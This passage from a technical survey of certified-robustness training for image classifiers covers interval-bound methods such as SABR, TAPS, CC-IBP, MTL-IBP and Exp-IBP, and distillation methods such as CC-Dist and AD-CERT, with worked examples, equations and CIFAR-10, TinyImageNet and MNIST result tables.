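In real networks, a smaller box helps more than this linear example suggests. Suppose a ReLU's input interval is centred at −1. With radius 1.5, the output interval is [0, 0.5], and with radius 3 it is [0, 2], so doubling the input width quadruples the output width. Müller and colleagues prove that, on average, output width grows more than proportionally with input width whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same size. Trained networks have more inactive than active ReLUs, which suggests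 such an imbalance. When measured on trained networks, the interval loss grew roughly exponentially with λ.

Müller and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the ordinary loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It was 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05 and 0.56 for IBP. A step that lowers the SABR loss is therefore more likely to improve standard accuracy than one that lowers the IBP loss. They measured each loss on the network trained with it, so the figures reflect differences between the networks as well as between the losses.

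### TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, attacks later

SABR shrinks the region for all layers alike. The interval error accumulates with depth, however, so a box small enough for the last layers may regularise the first ones too little. TAPS, the method of Mao and colleagues, treats early and late layers differently. IBP carries the full ε-box through the early layers and produces a box $[\underline z,\overline z]$ of intermediate values. PGD then searches this box for inputs to the later layers $g$ that favour a rival, with a separate attack for each rival class:

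$$L_{\mathrm{TAPS}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}\exp\big(\max_{z\in[\underline z,\overline z]}\,[\,g_i(z)-g_y(z)\,]\big)\Big).$$

The box is too large and the attack may fall short of the maximum, so the two errors partly cancel.

Backpropagation needs to know how the attack's point $\hat z$ depends on the ends of the box, and PGD provides no useful derivative. TAPS therefore substitutes one. For each coordinate $k$ and its lower bound, this *gradient connector* is

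$$\frac{\partial \hat z_k}{\partial \underline z_k}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\hat z_k-\underline z_k}{0.5\,(\overline z_k-\underline z_k)}\Big),$$

with a mirrored formula for the upper bound. A point at the lower end passes its whole gradient to the lower bound, and a point in the middle passes nothing to either. The early layers can thus learn to produce tighter boxes, which they can't do in COLT.

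On the worked network, TAPS gives the same margin as IBP, −0.6, if the attack starts after the ReLUs. The box around (1, 0) allows both outputs to be 0.2, and the attack finds that corner. TAPS removes only looseness that would arise in the later layers, and this network's error comes from boxing $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately.

In practice, it matters whether each rival class gets its own attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, with a single ReLU layer after the split, training with one shared attack reached only 31.47% standard accuracy, compared with 97.94% with separate attacks.

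TAPS alone doesn't regularise enough for certification, so Mao and colleagues minimise the product $L_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\cdot L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$, which is small if either factor is small. They also weight the two parts of its gradient:

$$w\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\;+\;L_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

Setting $w=1$ gives the true gradient of the product, up to a constant factor. The default, $w=5$, puts more weight on TAPS. STAPS combines this method with SABR by starting from SABR's small box instead of the full one in both the TAPS loss and the IBP factor.

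### Convex combinations and expressive losses

Much simpler combinations work about as well. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mix the two ends with a single coefficient α between 0 and 1. Write $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for the loss at the attack's point and $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ for the interval loss on the whole ε-box. CC-IBP mixes the margins, MTL-IBP the losses and Exp-IBP the logarithms of the losses:

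$$L_{\mathrm{CC}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-[(1-\alpha)\,m_i(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,\underline m_i(x,\varepsilon)]}\Big),$$
$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{Exp}}=L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha} .$$

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ *expressive* if it meets three conditions:

- $L_{\mathrm{adv}}\le L_\alpha\le L_{\mathrm{ver}}$ for every α, where $L_{\mathrm{ver}}$ is the loss computed from a verifier's bounds, here $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$;
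- $L_\alpha$ is continuous and monotonically increasing in α;
- $L_0=L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $L_1=L_{\mathrm{ver}}$.

All three combinations satisfy the definition. SABR does too, with λ as α, because its boxes are nested and interval bounds can't get looser when a box shrinks inside another. Gowal and colleagues' mixture doesn't, because it equals the ordinary loss at one end rather than the adversarial loss.

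For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as the losses from the other two combinations. The table gives the losses at (1, 0) in the worked network, where the true worst-case loss is 0.598.

| α or λ | SABR and CC-IBP | Exp-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 1.037 | 1.037 | 1.037 |

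SABR and CC-IBP coincide here because interval widths around (1, 0) grow in exact proportion to the radius. They would differ in a deeper network.

MTL-IBP always includes the full interval bound of −0.6, so it affects the worked network differently from SABR. However small α is, scaling up the outputs eventually raises the loss. With the hidden weights fixed, the best scale for the four points is about 21 times the original at α = 0.01, about 8 times at α = 0.1, and zero from α = 0.5 upwards. At α = 0.01 and the best scale, the true worst-case loss at (1, 0) is 0.015 but the IBP loss is 12.5, so the IBP term makes up most of the total loss of 0.14 even with a weight of 1%. To reduce the loss further, training has to change the hidden weights that make the bound loose.

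CC-IBP gives a loss of only 0.018 on the same scaled network, so there the bound hardly matters. De Palma and colleagues describe this difference in general terms. If a network already resists attacks by a wide margin, CC-IBP gives the bound little weight, while MTL-IBP continues to penalise it. This helps explain why the best α for MTL-IBP can be tiny. These are the values that De Palma and colleagues chose for their main comparison:

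| Data and ε | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A large radius needs a large α because branch and bound can contribute less to verification there. For ε = 2/255, De Palma and colleagues also ran the attack at a radius of 4.2/255. The adversarial point can then lie outside the ε-box, so $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ may exceed $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ and the first condition of their definition need not hold.

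When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR as carefully as the three combinations on TinyImageNet, all four performed similarly and clearly beat earlier published results. This supports their claim that the freedom to choose a point between the attack loss and the bound loss matters more than the exact formula. It also means some earlier differences between methods came from tuning. For the main results, they followed common practice and tuned directly on the evaluation images, which makes the absolute accuracies somewhat optimistic.

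### What happens as the bound term shrinks

Mao and colleagues report the clearest numerical sweep, for TAPS on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The bound term's influence decreases down the table, and the last column gives the average verification time per image. The rows from $w=15$ on cover only the test images that the verifier finished within two days.

| Loss | Standard | Under attack | Certified | Time |
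|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| $w=1$ | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 4.5 s |
| $w=5$ | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| $w=10$ | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| $w=15$ | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 s |
| $w=20$ | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS alone | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

Standard accuracy rises by more than a percentage point as $w$ increases to 20. Certified accuracy peaks at $w=5$, less than half a point above IBP, and then collapses. Accuracy under attack stays near 94% throughout, so the collapse is probably due to the verifier's limits rather than a boundary that has moved too close to the images. A faster verifier would shift the peak towards weaker bound terms.

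Müller and colleagues found the same dependence on the verifier when they varied SABR's λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and tested on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as λ fell and the box shrank. At λ = 1, interval bounds, DeepPoly and branch and bound certified almost the same number of images. As λ fell, the number certified by interval bounds dropped quickly and the number certified by DeepPoly dropped more slowly. The number certified by branch and bound rose before it fell. The pattern was stronger in narrower networks, which regularisation harms more easily.

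De Palma and colleagues varied α in their three combined losses, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, on CIFAR-10. As α grew, standard accuracy fell steadily, while certified accuracy measured with branch and bound sometimes rose before falling. The best compromise between the two at 8/255 was near α = 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, while Exp-IBP worked well only in a narrow range around 0.1.

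TAPS has a second setting, the layer at which the attack takes over from IBP. At 2/255, leaving more layers to the attack raised standard accuracy, and certified accuracy could rise too with branch and bound, until the attack covered most of the network. At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with one ReLU layer after the split. With more layers, accuracy dropped suddenly and recovered only slowly. Mao and colleagues suspect that the IBP factor then dominates a harder optimisation problem.

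### Is the most accurate estimate the best loss?

SABR and TAPS are both based on the idea that a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss trains a better network. Mao and colleagues compared the methods' estimates with an exact solver's results on a small digit-recognition network. The average error of SABR's estimates was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. The methods with more accurate estimates also achieved higher certified accuracy on that network.

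De Palma and colleagues tested the idea by varying α within one method at a time. They trained CNN7 with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the other 20% for validation. For each method, they tried five values of α at each radius. They approximated the worst-case loss with the upper bound that branch and bound found in 15 seconds per logit difference. They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of this bound and the ordinary loss.

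The best network was often not the one whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss. The best coefficients gave training losses above the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The 2/255 result is more informative because the branch-and-bound loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, so training there worked best with a deliberate overestimate. Training on the exact worst-case loss would not favor networks that are easier to verify. The comparison used only 100 validation images and a coarse grid of coefficients, so it refutes the rule that a closer match is better but doesn't establish another rule.

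### Unsound losses and valid certificates

These training losses are guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss only at the settings where they reduce to IBP. At other settings, the attack may miss the worst point, and with a small box or a small coefficient, the training loss can then fall below the worst-case loss. In the worked network, for example, both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero in the left quarter of the box around (0, 0), so PGD never moves from a starting point such as (−0.3, 0). SABR with λ = 0.1 computes a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31 there, although the true worst-case margin is 0.2 and the true loss is 0.60. MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.32.

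The final certificate is still valid because it doesn't depend on the training loss. Training only chooses the weights, and a verifier then computes sound bounds for those weights over the entire ε-box. De Palma and colleagues first tried IBP and CROWN on each image, then branch and bound with a limit of 30 minutes, usually stopping early if a proof looked unlikely. A misleading training loss can therefore lower certified accuracy, but it can't produce a false certificate. Unlike a low enough IBP loss, however, a low combined loss doesn't prove robustness.

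### Does a bound term also help against attacks?

Users who only need resistance to known attacks normally choose adversarial training. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) asked whether a bound term could improve adversarial training. They focused on *catastrophic overfitting*, a failure that can occur when the training attacks take a single gradient step. The network learns to resist that one step, but its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero.

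They compared MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP with a cheaper regulariser of their own, ForwAbs. It adds to the adversarial loss an estimate of the interval width that treats every ReLU as active:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda\sum_i\bar\delta^{\,n}_i,\qquad \bar\delta^{\,1}=2\varepsilon\,|W^{(1)}|\mathbf 1,\qquad \bar\delta^{\,k}=|W^{(k)}|\,\bar\delta^{\,k-1} .$$

Here λ is the weight of the regulariser, and $\bar\delta^{\,k}$ estimates the widths after layer $k$ of the network's $n$ layers. In the worked network, the estimate is 3.2 for every input. That equals the IBP width around (1, 0) and is twice the IBP width around (0, 0), where the ReLUs cut off half of each interval. Computing the estimate takes one pass through the network, while IBP takes two.

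On CIFAR-10, all three methods prevented catastrophic overfitting in an 18-layer residual network, even at ε = 24/255. At that radius, the resulting networks also withstood AutoAttack better than networks trained with five PGD steps, and they took less time to train. On the street-number dataset SVHN, however, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, where single-step training alone had avoided it.

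The failure has to do with depth. Before training, the IBP loss of the residual network was more than $10^{10}$ times that of the shallower convolutional networks. MTL-IBP adds α times this number to the loss. If α is small enough to keep training stable, the bound term becomes negligible once the IBP loss has fallen. Exp-IBP raises the IBP loss to the power α, and with α = 0.1 a factor of $10^{10}$ becomes a factor of 10. Its gradient,

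$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{Exp}}=L_{\mathrm{Exp}}\Big[(1-\alpha)\frac{\nabla L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{L_{\mathrm{adv}}}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\mathrm{IBP}}}{L_{\mathrm{IBP}}}\Big],$$

depends on the relative change in each loss, so the bound term keeps its influence at any size.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for CNN7 with a long training schedule, averaged over five runs. N-FGSM is a single-step attack with added noise, and ForwAbs builds on it. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10, but divided into 100 classes.

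| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

Exp-IBP beat five-step PGD at all three radii on CIFAR-10 (8/255, 16/255 and 24/255). Plain IBP, which uses no attack, did best at the two larger radii, but its lead over ten-step PGD at 16/255 is within the variation between runs. Its lead at 24/255 is clearer but has little practical value, since a constant classifier would get 10%. At 8/255, the most common of these radii, ten-step PGD beat IBP by more than ten points.

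On CIFAR-100, no bound term matched training with several attack steps, on this network or the deeper one. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, which they think makes the trade-off between certified and empirical robustness less favourable.

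## Can an empirically robust teacher improve a certified student?

The combined losses in the previous section compare a network's outputs with the correct label. *Knowledge distillation* also compares the outputs of the network in training, the *student*, with those of an already trained network, the *teacher*. Two methods from 2026, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, use an adversarially trained teacher to improve the accuracy of a certified student.

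### What the student copies

A label gives only the correct class, while a teacher's output also shows which other classes an image resembles. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

$$P_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

and a picture of a truck might get 90% for truck, 9% for car and 1% for ship. In its usual form, distillation adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the teacher's probabilities $P^t$ and the student's probabilities $P^s$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

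$$\mathrm{KL}(P^t\,\|\,P^s)=\sum_i P^t_i\,\ln\frac{P^t_i}{P^s_i},$$

which is zero only if the two agree. The student can also copy the teacher's *features*, the values that enter its last layer.

In CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the teacher and student normally share the CNN7 architecture and differ only in their training, whereas distillation often transfers the abilities of a large network to a small one. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is the network from the first section that had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack but 1.2% certified accuracy, measured on 500 images. Its standard accuracy is 88.23%, while networks trained with CC-IBP average 79.83%.

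An uncertifiable teacher can still be useful because the student copies its outputs on the training images rather than its weights. The worked network $m=h_1+h_2-1$ is such a teacher at ε = 0.4, since it is robust at all four examples but interval bounds (IBP) certify only two. Its features $(h_1,h_2)$ are (1, 1) at (1, 0), (0, 0) at (0, 0), (2, 0) at (0, 2) and (0, 2) at (0, −2). By the universal approximation theorem, a deeper student could output almost exactly these features throughout each example's box, with almost exact interval bounds. If the student also used the teacher's last layer, IBP would certify all four points with margins close to 1.

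### CC-Dist: copying features

CC-Dist, which De Palma introduced in February 2026, starts from a worst-case distance between features. Write $h$ for the student's features and $h^t$ for the teacher's:

$$R(x)=\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\lVert h(x')-h^t(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The distance is zero only if the student produces the teacher's features for the original image everywhere in the box. Computing it exactly is as impractical as computing the worst-case loss, so De Palma bounds it in the same two ways. Evaluating it at the attack's point $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ gives a lower bound. IBP gives an interval $[\underline h_i,\overline h_i]$ for every feature, and since the squared distance to a fixed number is largest at one end of an interval,

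$$R(x)\;\le\;\sum_i\max\Big\{\big(\underline h_i-h^t_i(x)\big)^2,\;\big(\overline h_i-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\Big\}.$$

This upper bound is loose because the intervals are too wide and because each feature may have a different worst input.

To combine the two bounds, CC-Dist shrinks the intervals towards the attacked features:

$$\underline h_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,\underline h,\qquad \overline h_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,\overline h .$$

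Putting these ends into the formula above gives a distance $R_\alpha$ that rises continuously from the attack's value at α = 0 to the IBP bound at α = 1. The full loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CC}}(\alpha)+\beta R_\alpha,\qquad \beta=\frac5w,$$

where $w$ is the number of features. Both terms use the same α. De Palma proves that passing the shrunken intervals through the last layer gives exactly the mixed margins of CC-IBP, so the two terms act on the same intervals.

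Suppose the student is an exact copy of the worked network. Around (1, 0), the true worst-case feature distance is 0.64, at the corners of the box. An attack that ends at (0.6, 0) gives a distance of 0.32, and $R_\alpha$ then rises to 0.72 at α = 0.5 and 1.28 at α = 1. The distillation loss is therefore positive even though the student has the teacher's exact weights. To reduce it, training has to keep the features close to the teacher's values across the whole box, which also makes them easier to bound.

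### How much accuracy the student gains

The table gives De Palma's averages over six runs for CC-IBP and CC-Dist. ImageNet64 contains photographs from 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data and ε | Teacher, standard | CC-IBP, standard | CC-Dist, standard | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
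| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

At the small radii, standard and certified accuracy both rise by more than the variation between runs can easily explain. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under attack also rises, from 69.03% to 70.62%. At 8/255, standard accuracy improves by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy is well within the variation between runs.

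Distillation recovers only part of the accuracy that certified training loses. At 2/255, it closes about 20% of the gap in standard accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher. It closes more than 40% of the gap on TinyImageNet, but only about 4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

De Palma attributes the weak effect at 8/255 to the larger difference between teacher and student. He also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius, where SortNet, a non-ReLU architecture, has higher certified accuracy. The first explanation fits ImageNet64 poorly, since the teacher's standard accuracy there is about 12 points above the student's, yet distillation still adds more than two points. The weight of the bounds may matter more. CC-Dist uses α = 0.5 at 8/255 and 0.01 or less in the other three settings, so the bounds may further limit how closely the student can match the teacher at 8/255.

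The idea also works with other certified-training losses. SABR-Dist bounds the feature distance on SABR's small box, MTL-Dist adds $R_\alpha$ to the MTL-IBP loss, and IBP-R-Dist uses only the distance at the attack's point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they raised standard accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 2.7 to 3.1 and 0.9 to 1.1 points. Only MTL-Dist's gains in certified accuracy clearly exceeded the variation between runs. At 8/255, SABR-Dist and MTL-Dist had no clear effect on any measure.

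On CIFAR-10, training the teacher and student took less than 20% longer than training with CC-IBP. On TinyImageNet, it took almost 70% longer, mostly because the teacher needed a longer schedule. De Palma estimates that verifying the students takes 55% to 75% longer, so part of the higher certified accuracy depends on the extra verification time.

### AD-CERT: copying probabilities

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, introduces a simpler loss, AD-CERT. It keeps the teacher out of the bounds altogether:

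$$L_{\mathrm{AD}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^t(x)\,\|\,P^s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

AD-CERT replaces the label in MTL-IBP's attack term with the probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. The student is trained to match those probabilities on the perturbed image found by an attack on the student. The IBP term still uses the correct label.

The teacher term isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT doesn't meet the definition of an expressive loss. The final certificates are still valid, as they are with the other combined losses. In a test on TinyImageNet, lowering α affected the three accuracies in the same way as it does with those losses.

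### Finite target margins

Replacing the label changes where the attack term stops pushing. For a fixed attack point, its derivative with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is

$$P^s_i(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-P^t_i(x) .$$

With a label, the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Softmax never reaches these values with finite logits, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. With the teacher's probabilities, the derivative is zero as soon as student and teacher agree. The student's margin between classes $i$ and $j$ is then

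$$\ln\frac{P^t_i(x)}{P^t_j(x)}=f^t_i(x)-f^t_j(x),$$

which is the teacher's own margin on the original image. In the truck example, the target is 2.3 against car and 4.5 against ship. Going past the target raises the loss again.

The worked network shows the effect on the balance between the two terms. The teacher is the original network, which has margins of 1 on all four clean examples. The student has the same hidden weights, and only the scale of its outputs is trained, with α = 0.01. The best scale for MTL-IBP, from the previous section, is about 21 times the original. For AD-CERT, it is about 4.7 times the original, and the IBP loss at (1, 0) is 2.9, compared with 12.5 for MTL-IBP.

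Scaling the outputs doesn't move the decision boundary, so any effect on the boundary must be indirect. Once the student reaches the target margins, the attack term no longer favours moving the boundary farther away to enlarge them. Training can then change the hidden weights to tighten the bounds with less opposition from the attack term. Smaller targets between similar classes, such as trucks and cars, may also let the boundary between them pass closer to the images. The paper suggests only that finite targets arguably make the objective smoother, and it doesn't measure distances to the boundary.

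The effect of the finite target also depends on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher's outputs in the example were ten times as large, its probabilities would be almost identical to labels, and the best scale would again be about 21.

### Results and a conflict between the papers

The next table shows AD-CERT's main results, with standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. The figures for MTL-IBP come from *CTBENCH* and those for CC-Dist from De Palma's first run.

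| Data and ε | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% / 98.37% | – | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% / 93.90% | – | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

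AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but its leads are small. On MNIST, it certifies only one more image out of 10,000 than the best TAPS or STAPS network in one setting and three more in the other. Its certified accuracy is less than half a point above CC-Dist's in each setting, while CC-Dist's standard accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points higher. The AD-CERT and CC-Dist papers also used different training code and verifiers.

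To remove such differences, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also trained the methods with one code base and the same teachers. The comparison includes RSLAD-CERT, which adds a second KL term comparing the student and teacher on the original image.

| Data and ε | AD-CERT | RSLAD-CERT | CC-Dist, reimplemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 79.87% / 64.36% | 81.04% / 59.80% |
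| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 53.95% / 35.19% | 54.32% / 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 41.39% / 27.14% | 43.79% / 23.57% |

Here AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy grows to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, mostly because CC-Dist's result is lower. CC-Dist's certified accuracy was 64.60% in De Palma's first run and averaged 64.43% over six runs, but was 59.80% in the reimplementation. On TinyImageNet, it fell from 27.88% to 23.57%.

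The reimplemented network was about as accurate as the one from De Palma's first run, both with and without attacks, but the verifier could prove much less about it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its standard accuracy was 81.04%, compared with 81.55% in the first run, and its accuracy under attack was 69.97%, compared with 70.71%.

The reimplementation kept De Palma's α and the same penalty on large weights, and the paper names the teacher as the main remaining difference. The paper tested four teachers at 8/255. CC-Dist certified 34.81% with a teacher trained on De Palma's short schedule, consistent with De Palma's average, and 33.75% with one trained for much longer. The teacher can account for about one point at that radius. The paper reports no such test at 2/255, where the reimplementation falls almost five points short of De Palma's result. The two teachers there have similar accuracies (88.67%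 and 88.23% on clean images, 72.41% and 73.26% under attack), so if the teacher explains the gap, it must be through a property that these accuracies don't measure.

The verifier could also contribute, since the reimplementation gave branch and bound up to 400 seconds per image, while De Palma allowed 600 seconds and used a different program. The shared training settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. The 5.4-point lead is therefore weak evidence that probabilities are better targets than features. De Palma's six runs are a better estimate of what CC-Dist can achieve when tuned, although he tuned it on the evaluation images.

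The comparison at 8/255 is more consistent. Over three runs in the shared code, average certified accuracy was 35.78% for AD-CERT, 34.68% for CC-Dist and 35.05% for MTL-IBP. But the MTL-IBP results varied by 0.90 points, so AD-CERT's advantage over MTL-IBP, which trains with labels, is uncertain.

### Which properties of the teacher matter?

Both papers changed parts of their methods to find out what the student needs from the teacher. Each row below is a single run on CIFAR-10.

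| Method and ε | Change | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, 2/255 | none | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| | no teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| | teacher with ordinary training | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| | student's features on the clean image only | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| | teacher's features on the attacked image | 81.39% | 64.15% |
| | probabilities instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |
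| AD-CERT, 8/255 | none | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | teacher with ordinary training | 53.31% | 35.37% |
| | teacher's probabilities on the attacked image | 51.79% | 35.03% |

At 2/255, a teacher without adversarial training raised the student's standard accuracy as much as an adversarially trained one did, but certified accuracy fell below what the student reached without a teacher. Copying features from an ordinary network evidently makes the student harder to certify. For AD-CERT at 8/255, switching to a teacher without adversarial training lowered the result by only about half a point, so part of AD-CERT's benefit may come from soft targets rather than from the teacher's robustness.

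Matching the teacher only on clean images worked almost as well as the full CC-Dist loss, because the CC-IBP term still trained the student for robustness. Without such a term, matching on clean images fails to make the student robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* trained students only to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on clean images. At 2/255, the student reached 89.89% standard accuracy, slightly more than the teacher, but only 30.72% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, accuracy under attack was just 0.52%. Students trained to match those probabilities on attacked images instead reached 73.62% under attack at 2/255 and 41.64% at 8/255, close to their teachers.

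De Palma found that features worked better than probabilities, which seems to contradict AD-CERT. But De Palma's test compared the teacher with CC-IBP's mixed margins, which include the interval bounds, while AD-CERT compares it with the student's actual output at the point found by the attack. The two results are compatible if probabilities are good targets for actual outputs but poor ones for bounds.

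A more accurate teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student either. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher with an 18-layer residual network, which raised the teacher's standard accuracy from 47.18% to 50.90%. The student's standard accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03%, and its certified accuracy from 27.40% to 26.09%. The residual teacher had trained for 30 passes over the data, compared with 100 for CNN7, so the test doesn't show whether the architecture or the shorter training caused the student's decline.

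## Can networks be built or regularised so that their boundaries are easy to certify?

Combined losses and distillation act on a network's outputs, so they move the decision boundary only indirectly. Other methods work with distances between inputs. Some add a penalty when the boundary, or a provable substitute for it, comes too close to an example. Others modify the neurons so that the logits can't change faster than a known rate, and a large enough margin on the original image then proves that small perturbations can't change the prediction.

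### Penalising small distances

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs in which no unit switches. *Provable Robustness of ReLU Networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this in a method called MMR, which tries to increase an example's distance to the edge of its region and its distance to the decision boundary of the linear function that applies there. The smaller of the two distances is a certified radius. At (1, 0) in the worked network $m=h_1+h_2-1$, both distances are 0.5, which is also the true distance to the network's decision boundary. At (0, 0), the true distance is again 0.5, but the certified radius is zero because both ReLUs are at their switching points.

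Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, point out that these regions are tiny even in robust networks, so the radius is useless as a certificate. The penalty still helps, because other verifiers can certify the trained networks. Their own method replaces the region with a linear bound that holds in the whole ε-box. For every rival class $i$,

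$$m_i(x') \;\ge\; U_i x' + p_i .$$

The inputs at which all the right-hand sides are positive form a polytope, the *polyhedral envelope*. Inside both the box and the envelope there can be no adversarial example, so if the original image $x$ is in the envelope, its certified radius is

$$\min\Big(\varepsilon,\;\min_{i\ne y}\frac{U_i x+p_i}{\lVert U_i\rVert_1}\Big),$$

where $\lVert U_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

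The usual check with the same linear bound certifies either the whole box or nothing. At (0, 0) with ε = 0.4, the linear relaxation gave $m \le x_1-0.2$, where $m$ has to be negative. The full box fails this check because $x_1$ can exceed 0.2, but the bound still proves that every input in the box with $x_1$ below 0.2 is safe, so the certified radius is 0.2. Starting from a smaller box tightens the bound. A box of radius ε puts the envelope's edge at distance $1-2\varepsilon$, and the certified radius is the smaller of these two values. It is largest when they are equal, at 1/3.

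For training, Liu and colleagues turn the distances into a hinge penalty,

$$\gamma\sum_i \max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d_i}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where $d_i$ is the signed distance to the edge for class $i$, γ is the weight of the penalty, and the sum covers only the closest edges. Scaling the network's outputs changes $U_i$ and $p_i$ by the same factor and leaves $d_i$ as it was. Unlike the IBP loss, the penalty therefore gives no incentive to shrink the outputs, and it vanishes once an edge is farther away than α. The full method adds adversarial training and measures the distances from the attacked image.

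The table shows their results, converted from error rates, for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. An exact solver produced the certificates.

| Training | Standard | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 72.96% | 51.47% | 11.50% |
| Wong–Kolter bound | 60.73% | 53.40% | 52.00% |
| MMR and adversarial | 64.64% | 50.73% | 45.80% |
| Envelope and adversarial | 73.34% | 56.65% | 52.13% |

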